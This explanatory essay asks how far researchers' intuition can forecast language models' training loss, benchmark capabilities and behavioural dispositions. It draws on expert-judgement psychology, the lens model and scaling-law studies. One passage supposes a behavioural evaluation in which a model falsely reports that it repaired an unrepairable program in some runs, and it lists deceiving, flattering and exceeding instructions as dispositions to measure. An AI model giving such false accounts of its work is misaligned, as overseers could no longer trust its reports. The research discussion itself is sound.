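# Feedback, validity and expert intuition about language models: training loss, capabilities and behaviour

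## What expert intuition needs, and the three things AI researchers try to foresee

Expert intuition is an experienced person's ability to judge a situation quickly, without working through the reasons. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, nurses, firefighters, doctors and investors, and have found that some deserve a great deal of trust and others very little. How far to trust intuition is also an issue for researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often have to guess how a model will turn out before they train it, and they base their decisions about what to build and what to check for partly on those guesses.

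Suppose a researcher has three strong intuitions about a model her laboratory is about to train. She expects its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to be slightly lower than the previous model's. She also expects it to solve about 70 per cent of the problems on a standard coding test and to be honest with its users. If she is equally sure of all three, her colleagues cannot use her confidence to decide which to act on.

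Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right. Her colleagues should look instead at how predictable the task is and what chance she has had to learn it.

### Two traditions and one account of intuition

The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Gary Klein belonged to naturalistic decision making, a school whose researchers study how experienced people decide in the field and mostly admire them. The school grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters rapidly picked out the most promising moves, which mediocre players often didn't consider at all, and William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. In 1986, Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders and found that they usually thought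 of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, imagined carrying out an action that suited it, and went ahead if they foresaw no problems. If they did foresee one, they changed the plan or turned to the next most plausible one.

Daniel Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases school, which studies mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they produce. The school traces its suspicion of experts to a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas forecast better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the book while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict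 how the man would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but this did not weaken the feeling, which he named the illusion of validity.

Both men accept Simon's definition of skilled intuition, in which a situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way that anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

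If intuition is recognition, it depends on cues that can be recognised. Kahneman and Klein therefore require an environment of high validity, meaning one with stable relations between cues that could in principle be identified and the outcomes that follow. Validity is a property of the task, not of the judge. They also require that the judge has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and leaves no doubt whether the judgement was right. Three of their cases show that meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other.

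Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers first asked how, the nurses could not explain, but interviews about particular incidents brought out a range of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them. So the cues were real, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them.

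Fire commanders also work with valid cues, since a building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and many have more than a decade of experience with real and imagined fires. Kahneman and Klein point out, however, that a crew is in a different position when a skyscraper's structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Signs of collapse may well exist there too, but nobody in the crew has had the chance to learn them.

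Stock pickers can see every day whether yesterday's guess was right, but even feedback this fast and clear can't teach them to predict prices. If public information could predict how a share will do, buyers and sellers would already have moved the price to reflect it. Some traders will do well by luck, and Kahneman and Klein expect them to mistake the luck for skill.

An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker has high validity because a good player reliably finds favourable bets, even though she loses many of them. Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience teaches the wrong lessons.

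### Why confidence is a poor guide

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. A quick check would show that it costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities in Shane Frederick's research got it wrong. Kahneman and Klein use the puzzle to show that wrong intuitions come to mind just as right ones do, quickly and without alternatives, so people can't tell them apart by how they feel. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available evidence is, and thin, repetitive evidence is very consistent.

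People also tend to answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When they are told that a student could read fluently at age four, they guess a university grade average as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly connected. The researcher with a feeling about her model's honesty could easily do something similar. She may have spent weeks talking to earlier versions and found them candid and pleasant, and that impression may come to mind as the answer to the harder question of what the new model will do in situations she has never seen.

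Her job title does not settle the matter either. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Decision researchers looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, and cognitive psychologists at people who work on static problems such as those of physics. Kahneman and Klein repeat his lists of professions. Livestock and soil judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts showed expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. The analogy between this second group and people who predict the behaviour of language models is only suggestive,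 because a researcher can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a patient.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others, and they believe it is the rule. Even tasks that look almost identical can differ in this way. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that a financial analyst can put a sound value on a company's stock, because earnings and a few other cues largely determine it, but can hardly ever predict how the price will change.

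Fractionation makes overconfidence worse, because people who succeed at one task trust their judgements about another more than they should. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may well be good at predicting training loss. That would not be evidence that she can predict whether a model will be honest, and she could not tell from how confident she feels where her skill ends.

### Loss, capabilities and dispositions

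A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, software feeds the model text from an enormous collection. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and with rewards for good answers, until it works as an assistant.

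**Pretraining loss** is the average error in this prediction. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms; with a probability of one eighth the loss would be 2.08. Lower is better, though no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. One observation of loss is a single number that a computer works out by running the model over text held back from training. It needs no human judgement, and one training run yields many such numbers.

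A **capability** is what a model can do at its best. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of marking. On a coding benchmark, the model writes a program for each problem, and a computer runs it against a set of tests. One observation is a score, such as 70 per cent for solving 350 of 500 problems. People choose the problems and write the tests, even when the marking is automatic.

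A **disposition** is what a model tends to do across situations, such as deceive, flatter or exceed its instructions. Honesty is a disposition, and a high score for knowledge does not establish it, because a model can give the true answer in one conversation and a flattering falsehood in another. Researchers measure dispositions with behavioural evaluations. For example, they might ask a model to repair a program that cannot be repaired, then check whether its final report admits the failure. They might find that the model claimed success in 4 out of 100 runs with this task and wording. Someone has to decide what counts as a false claim, and the figure may not hold for a different task or user.

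The three targets appear to differ in feedback density, which is the number of independent outcomes per unit of time or cost that a forecaster can compare with a prior expectation. A researcher who reads a hundred benchmark results without first guessing any of them learns the results but gets little practice at forecasting.

She may also not be using intuition at all. If she plots the losses of a series of small models against the computing power each used, fits a curve and reads off the value for a larger model, she has made a calculation. Its success would be evidence about loss and the formula, but not about the quality of her hunches. She uses intuition when she judges that a curve looks wrong before she can say why. The distinction matters because formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine,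 in which mechanical prediction beat human judgement in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. They expect formulas to do better where the cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and where the task is so regular that people fail mainly through occasional lapses of attention.

A useful formula also needs, among other things, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that will not soon change and make it obsolete. Training loss is easy to measure reliably, but honesty can be measured reliably only as far as researchers agree on what to count.

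### The predictability gradient

The predictability gradient is the claim that forecasts are best for loss, worse for capabilities and worst for behaviour. It could be false, and even if the order is right, the explanation could be wrong. Researchers may foresee behaviour badly because they have seen too few clear outcomes, in which case more and better evaluations should help. Or behaviour may not depend in any regular way on what they can observe beforehand, in which case no amount of practice would help, just as it does not help stock pickers.

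Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made an early version of the claim in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that loss improves smoothly as models grow, while particular skills appear abruptly. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and the full 280-billion version scored 60.

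Ganguli and colleagues saw no contradiction between the smooth curve and the jumps. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model produces, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over everything changes slowly. Similarly, a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. This explanation depends on the quantities being predicted and would hold however much practice a forecaster had, so it concerns validity rather than feedback.

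But their division had two levels, not three. The first was general performance, and the second combined specific capabilities with the open-ended inputs that people give models and the open-ended outputs that models produce. They did not rank behaviour below capabilities, and one of their results fits badly with such a ranking. The toxicity of their models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with model size, so this measure of behaviour followed a more regular curve than addition did. However, the evidence on both sides consists largely of curves that researchers drew after the models existed. A smooth curve suggests that somebody could have made a good forecast, but it doesn't show that anybody did.

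Ten years earlier, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had used Shanteau's criteria to assess forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala drew on his work and on Kahneman and Klein's to list the properties of tasks at which experts do well or badly. Experts do better when the subject is static, when the task is repeated, when the problem can be broken into parts, and above all when they get feedback, preferably at once. They found only one property clearly in the forecasters' favour: people expect some errors in this field. Most of these forecasters would never receive any feedback on the dates they predicted.

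They also reported, from 95 such forecasts, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. That result is invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the column as recording who was an expert, and both agreed that there had been a mistake. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* judges such forecasts more leniently, as less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative.

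The argument from the properties of the task still holds after the correction, but it applies only partly to the researcher's three feelings. Human-level AI would arrive once, whereas developers keep releasing new models, each with a loss, benchmark scores and behaviour that can be compared with what people expected. Armstrong and Sotala's list also includes both predictability and feedback. Dating human-level AI does badly on both, so we can't tell from that task alone which of them is to blame for poor forecasts.

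## Telling an unpredictable task from an untrained judge

A judge may predict poorly because the task lacks usable cues or because she has not learned them. Her hits and misses alone do not show which is true, but psychologists can often tell from a record of what she saw, what she predicted and what happened.

### The lens model

In 1952 the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed that people judge things they cannot observe directly by using imperfect cues, which stand between them and the world like a lens. A trainee nurse, for example, cannot see an infection, but she can see a baby's colour and how well he feeds. Suppose she uses such signs to estimate how ill each of 200 babies is, and laboratory tests later show how ill each one was. A researcher can then fit two regressions, formulas that give each cue a weight. One predicts the test results from the cues, and the other predicts the nurse's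 estimates from the same cues.

The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, combines the two:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Every symbol except the square roots is a correlation, which is 0 when two things have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the nurse's estimates and the test results. It measures her accuracy.
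- R_e is environmental predictability, or how closely the best weighting of the cues predicts the test results. It expresses the validity of the environment as a number.
- R_s is consistency, or how closely a fixed weighting of the cues reproduces the nurse's estimates. It is low if she judges the same signs differently on Monday and on Tuesday.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
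- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is above zero if the nurse uses something real that the researcher left off the list of cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that simple weights do not capture.

If C is zero, the equation reduces to accuracy = G × R_e × R_s. Suppose C is zero for both the nurse and a political forecaster who predicts events ten years ahead, and their figures are as follows.

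| | Political forecaster | Trainee nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the task, R_e | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Matching, G | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, r_a | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy with perfect matching and consistency | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The forecaster and the nurse are equally inaccurate, but the forecaster is already very good at his job. If he weighted every cue perfectly and consistently, his accuracy would rise only from 0.20 to 0.25, while the nurse's could rise to 0.90. Feedback can change G and R_s, which describe the judge, but it can't change R_e, so only the nurse has much to gain from it.

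A low R_e does not prove that a task is unpredictable, however, because R_e depends on which cues the researcher listed. The experienced nurses in the infection study used some signs that were not in the medical literature. A researcher who listed only the cues in textbooks would have underestimated how predictable infection was, and the nurses' extra knowledge would have raised C. If the political forecaster had a C of 0.5, his accuracy would be about 0.41, well above the 0.25 that the listed cues allow. That would suggest he was using cues the researcher had not listed.

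### Why people fail to detect lies

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, applied the lens model to lie detection, a real task that people do badly. An earlier review of 206 studies had found that people tell lies from truths correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One explanation was that they look for the wrong signs. In surveys, averted eyes were the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of 58 countries, although liars do not avert their eyes noticeably more than other people. The rival explanation was that liars behave almost the same as people telling the truth.

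Hartwig and Bond gathered 153 samples of speakers whose honesty other people had judged, and calculated how strongly 66 cues correlated with those judgements, rather than relying on what people said they looked for. Eye contact mattered little (−0.15). People were much more inclined to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or whose account seemed inconsistent (0.49).

People largely used the right cues. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each cue correlated with being judged a liar and with actually lying, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. A full lens model analysis also found very strong matching. But the cues were weak. For example, liars give fewer details than truth tellers, but the correlation between detail and lying is only −0.20. People already use this cue, and if anything they rely on it too much, since its correlation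 with being judged a liar is −0.37.

Lie-catchers are therefore in much the same position as political forecasters. Hartwig and Bond conclude that teaching people the valid cues would help less than finding ways to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently. So people can sometimes raise a low R_e by changing the task to yield better cues. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, typically of students lying on request, and cues might be stronger elsewhere.

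The study also shows why it is risky to rely on experts' accounts of which cues they use. People who believed they watched a speaker's eyes were mostly responding to something else.

An easier test is to compare experts with beginners. People who assess honesty for a living do no better than anyone else, which fits the finding that the cues are weak. Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of long-term political and economic forecasts similarly found that highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the problem lies in the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

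That may be true, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because experts would also do no better than beginners if valid cues existed but the experts had never had the feedback to learn them. Kahneman and Klein themselves describe the feedback that intelligence analysts get on their long-term judgements as delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Hartwig and Bond have a stronger case because they measured the cues as well as the judges. Success is easier to interpret than failure, since one person or formula that reliably forecasts well on new cases is enough to show that usable cues exist.

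### Formulas, inconsistency and weak cues

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. Accuracy averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81. The published version (2008) used a slightly different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers and had the same main conclusions.

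One of those conclusions is that people can use cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. Across all the tasks in the working paper, matching and consistency were almost uncorrelated with R_e (−0.01 and 0.08). Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of skill when tasks differ in predictability, because a skilled judge can score lower on a noisy task than a careless judge does on a predictable one. The lack of correlation only partly holds in the 48 field studies, where judges were more consistent in more predictable environments (0.52).

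The averages do not show how predictable professional work is, since about 80 per cent of the tasks came from laboratories, often with two or three artificial cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* covered 31 studies and corrected for measurement error and other design faults that earlier reviews had not corrected. Measurement error lowers R_e. If the laboratory test for infection is unreliable, the babies' illness will look less predictable than it is, and the nurse will look worse at judging it than she is.

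The equation also helps to explain why simple formulas so often forecast better than people, as they did in Paul Meehl's 1954 review and in the later review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues. A formula fitted to past outcomes is perfectly consistent and has the best available weights, so its accuracy is close to R_e if it was fitted to enough cases and new cases resemble the old ones. A person's accuracy is R_e multiplied by two numbers below one, plus whatever accuracy she gains from knowledge that the formula leaves out. At the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth found, those two numbers would put her accuracy about a third below what the cues allow.

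Much of the loss comes from inconsistency. In a study by Lewis Goldberg (1970), which Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg had profiles of 861 patients. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, copying how that clinician weighted the scales, mistakes included, and then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They contained no better information about mental illness, so they were most likely more accurate because they applied each clinician's policy the same way every time.

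Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping". Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that it would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, though they note that only a test on new cases can establish the gain. It would raise the trainee nurse's accuracy only from 0.20 to 0.27, because her main problem is using the wrong weights.

A second reason formulas succeed, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that statistical analysis finds weak cues better than people do. They also think critics have drawn the wrong lesson from Meehl's work. The studies contain no cases in which a formula found a highly valid cue that clinicians had missed. Where a simple, valid cue exists, people with enough experience and rapid feedback will usually find it, unless the feedback misleads them. In the tasks that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the formulas were often wrong, though less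 often than the clinicians. In lending, a typical case, few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so banks have largely handed the decision to formulas.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that the gain from bootstrapping was larger in predictable tasks. When C is zero, the gain is G × R_e × (1 − R_s), so an inconsistent judge has more accuracy to lose when R_e is high. The claim that people do especially badly with weak cues therefore also requires G or R_s to fall as the cues get weaker. The field studies support a fall in consistency (R_s), but not in matching (G). The evidence that formulas usually do at least as well as people is much better than the evidence for any one account of where their advantage is greatest.

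People do not readily use decision aids. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked participants to judge from five cues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77 per cent of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

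### How feedback fails

Even when a task has usable cues, a judge can learn them only if her feedback is good enough. Karelaia and Hogarth compared judges at the beginning and end of 163 learning tasks, with about 100 practice trials on average. Accuracy rose by 0.18. Judges improved most clearly when the experimenters told them how the cues actually relate to the outcome (task information). Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that only showing judges the right answer after each trial helped. Earlier studies had suggested that it helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones.

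This is awkward for anyone who expects people to gain expertise by seeing results. It does not refute Kahneman and Klein, because a hundred laboratory trials provide far less experience than a nurse's years on a ward. But it does suggest that people learn a complicated rule slowly from outcomes, even when the feedback is sound. Often it isn't, because feedback can be too thin, too late, unclear, missing for some decisions, or systematically misleading.

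Feedback is thin when its density is low, and only independent outcomes count towards density, because repeated measurements of one case add little. The nurse learns more about a baby from five blood tests than from one, but hardly more about how to recognise infection in other babies.

When feedback is long delayed, the judge may have forgotten what she based her judgement on, or the world may have changed before she can use the lesson. Delay can also contribute to the overconfidence that comes with fractionated expertise. Kahneman and Klein mention psychotherapists and finance professionals, who gain confidence from seeing plenty of short-term results and carry it over to long-term judgements.

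Feedback is ambiguous when the judge can argue about whether she was right. If she forecasts that relations between two countries will "deteriorate", she can claim to have been right after almost anything that happens. Feedback is unambiguous only if people agree beforehand on what would count as a hit or a miss.

Feedback is censored when acting on some judgements prevents the outcomes that would have tested them. Suppose an admissions officer in effect picks students at random. She admits 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 per cent of all applicants would succeed if admitted. She will see about 140 of her 200 students succeed, and may well conclude that she is a good judge. She will never see that about 560 of the 800 she rejected would have succeeded too. If good teaching then raises the success rate to 85 per cent, she will see 170 successes and feel even more confident in her judgement,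 although the extra 30 are due to the teaching.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this kind of selective feedback in 1978. In their model, a judge's confidence depends on her experience and on the frequency and weight of the positive and negative feedback she receives. A judge who mostly sees her successes can therefore become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. AI laboratories have the same problem when they cancel training runs that look unpromising, because nobody learns which of them would have turned out well.

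Biased feedback is complete but wrong. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, retell the story of a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before he made his predictions, and the patients then fell ill. He was infecting them himself, because he did not wash his hands between patients.

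The physician's feedback was frequent and clear, and every case seemed to confirm his skill, so more feedback would only have made him more confident. Using the lens model wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because his predictions did correlate with the outcomes, and a correlation can't show whether a judge foresaw an event or caused it. To find out, he would have had to write down his predictions from the doorway and not touch the patients' tongues.

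Hogarth and colleagues use the story to introduce a more exact definition of wicked environments. An environment is kind if the information people learn from closely matches the information they face when they use what they have learned, and wicked if it does not. The admissions officer's environment is wicked, however much feedback she gets, because she learns only from the students she admitted but uses what she learns to judge all applicants.

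Even a clear and accurate outcome gives a judge feedback on her forecast only if she made one. In the lens model, cues and outcomes are enough to estimate R_e, but G, R_s and r_a all require a record of her judgements. A vague memory of what she expected is a poor substitute, because she can easily adjust it to fit the result. She needs to have recorded her forecast beforehand, preferably as a number.

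### How many outcomes it takes to learn a cue

Suppose that feedback is prompt, clear, complete and honest. How much of it a judge needs still depends on how strong the cues are. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many cases it takes to detect a correlation r:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

The function artanh stretches correlations near 1 so that they are easier to compare. The figure 1.96 sets the test at the usual 5 per cent level, so a useless cue would pass it one time in twenty. The figure 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real cue.

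| Correlation between cue and outcome | Cases needed | Time at one case a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 10 | 10 weeks |
| 0.3 | about 85 | 20 months |
| 0.1 | about 780 | 15 years |

The number of cases needed to learn a weak cue grows roughly with the inverse square of its strength, so a cue one third as strong takes about nine times as many cases. A few weeks' experience can therefore be enough for one task while a whole career is too little for another, even if both give the same feedback at the same speed.

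The calculation is only a guide to how people learn. It can overstate the number of cases needed, because a nurse starts noticing a sign before it is statistically significant, and her training tells her where to look. In other respects the figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the judge already knows which cue to test, remembers every case accurately and sees cases that are independent of one another. A judge who tests 20 possible cues and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent needs about 160 cases, instead of 85, to detect a cue with a correlation of 0.3.

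They also assume that the relation between cue and outcome stays the same. A forecaster who gets 50 good outcomes a year needs more than 15 years to detect a cue with a correlation of 0.1. If the relation changes every two or three years, she will never have enough cases to learn it, however carefully she keeps records.

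## Pretraining loss: many cheap observations of a regular quantity

Loss probably comes closer to meeting both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions than capabilities or behaviour do. It depends in a regular way on things the researcher knows before training starts, and she can observe it thousands of times a day with small models. Even so, the field made a large and expensive mistake about it, and almost all the evidence of good forecasts comes from forecasts made with formulas rather than intuition.

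### A formula with two cues

Researchers can forecast loss well from two cues, the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the most widely used formula in 2022:

L(p, d) = e + z/pⁱ + h/dᵏ

Loss is the sum of a floor, a penalty for the model's limited size, and a penalty for the limited amount of text it has seen. The floor e, or irreducible loss, would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Both penalties shrink as p and d grow, quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers estimate the constants e, z, h, i and k from finished training runs.

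*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives values from the research institute Epoch AI's reanalysis of Hoffmann's data: e = 1.817, z = 482.0, h = 2085.43, i = 0.3478 and k = 0.3658. Training compute, the amount of calculation a run needs, is roughly 6 × p × d, so each row of this table needs 100 times as much compute as the row above it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
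|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.95 |

*Skaling* (2026) compares several versions of the formula and reports that Hoffmann's accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss across one large collection of runs. In lens-model terms, this is an environmental predictability (R_e) above 0.99, compared with an average of 0.79 in the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed. The formula is less reliable outside the range of the runs used to fit it. In the same collection, its error was about three times as large for runs far beyond that range as for runs within it.

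### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast of this kind is several model generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their losses, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is compute and c is the floor. OpenAI then used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss. Each small run used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. (The abstract's figure of 1/1,000 also covers a forecast of coding-test scores, for which OpenAI used larger runs.) OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results. It tested the prediction on its own code, which was not in the training data, and reported that it was highly accurate.

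Practice does not easily explain this success. A laboratory trains a model of this size about once a generation, so OpenAI's staff had no series of finished GPT-4s to learn from. The forecast worked because the relation they had measured in small models also held in a much larger one. Feedback helped only indirectly, by providing the data points to which they fitted the curve.

OpenAI had also worked to make the relation hold. Its engineers could not tune such a large model by trial and error, so they spent much of the project building software and training methods that would behave predictably at every size. This is similar to how lie detection researchers can raise a low R_e by changing the task to produce better cues.

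*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a refit of the GPT-4 results, which suggests that OpenAI needed the right formula as well as good data. Adding a floor to the curve raises R² from 0.96 to 0.9999. However, the refit covers compute up to GPT-4's own, so it describes the outcome and does not repeat the forecast.

OpenAI's forecast is one success that the company chose to publish about its own work. It shows that someone can predict loss across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, but not how often such predictions succeed.

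### What a researcher can see in a day

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in less than an hour on a single graphics processor. A researcher with eight processors could finish at least 190 of these runs a day. Lourie and colleagues measured each run's loss at eight points in training, both before and after a final phase in which they lowered the learning rate (how far the software moves the parameters at each step). With 16 measurements per run, the researcher would see about 3,000 losses a day.

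Most of those measurements are not independent, because a badly configured run tends to do badly at every point. The number of runs, 190, is a better measure of feedback density, provided she predicted the loss of each. By the calculation in the previous section, a judge needs about 85 cases to detect a cue that correlates at 0.3 with the outcome. That would take 20 months at one case a week, but less than half a day at the rate of these runs.

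Feedback becomes scarce as models approach the size that laboratories care about. Compute grows with the square of model size when researchers increase the training text in proportion, so one run with a billion parameters takes more compute than 60,000 runs with 4 million.

Each observation is also precise. Suppose the researcher measures loss on 10 million tokens of held-out text. The loss on single tokens varies a great deal, since the end of a common phrase costs the model almost nothing and an unusual surname may cost it 10 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). If the standard deviation is 2.5 nats and the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average is

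2.5 / √10,000,000 ≈ 0.0008 nats.

The true figure is larger because tokens come in documents, and a document full of chemical formulas or in a rare dialect is hard to predict throughout. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and the losses within a document correlate at only 0.02. The variance of the average then rises by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21, and the standard error rises to about 0.0036 nats. If she compares two models on the same text, much of this error cancels because the same documents are hard for both.

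Chance differences between training runs matter more. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance details of a run. The runs' final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. The formula predicts a drop more than 60 times as large, 0.40 nats, between the first two rows of the table above. A researcher can see an effect of that size in a single pair of runs. Loss is this steady because it is averaged over millions of tokens, and this averaging may explain part of the predictability gradient without any appeal to feedback.

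The feedback is also almost unambiguous, although researchers have to compare models on the same text and correct for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Lourie and colleagues made this correction by measuring loss per character.

### A regularity that a few runs do not reveal

Researchers can miss a pattern even when observations are precise and take little compute. Lourie and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters follow scaling laws, but that most researchers had not searched hard enough to see this. Researchers had previously concluded that scaling laws were unreliable for models that small.

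The formula describes the lowest loss a model can reach at a given size and amount of text. To reach it, researchers must choose good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the software processes before each adjustment to the model). Lourie and colleagues picked these settings at random from wide ranges, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and trained more than 3,800 models in their main experiment. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 million and 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million.

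| Configurations tried at each size | What the fitted formula showed |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | No law they could estimate reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With four random tries at each size, a researcher would find such a configuration about 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. She would often compare a badly tuned small model with a fairly well tuned large one, and the difference in tuning would hide the effect of size. With 64 tries, she would almost certainly find a good configuration for both.

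Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the law's squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, but they could still recognise the law without this step.

The experiment suggests that high validity and many outcomes may not be enough. R_e depends on which cues a researcher lists. If she lists only size and data while the settings vary at random, small models look much less predictable than they are. She would probably not notice, because every run would give her prompt, exact feedback.

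Even the accurate laws extrapolated well only over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, the curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the samples gave very different estimates of the floor. The floor has little effect on small models, whose penalties are large, but it accounts for nearly all the loss of a huge one.

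This can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements, pre-norm and post-norm, for normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Pre-norm did better at every size they explored. When they let each arrangement have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm came out ahead at larger sizes. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They had to use judgement to choose between them, and favoured pre-norm partly because post-norm was harder to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had tested.

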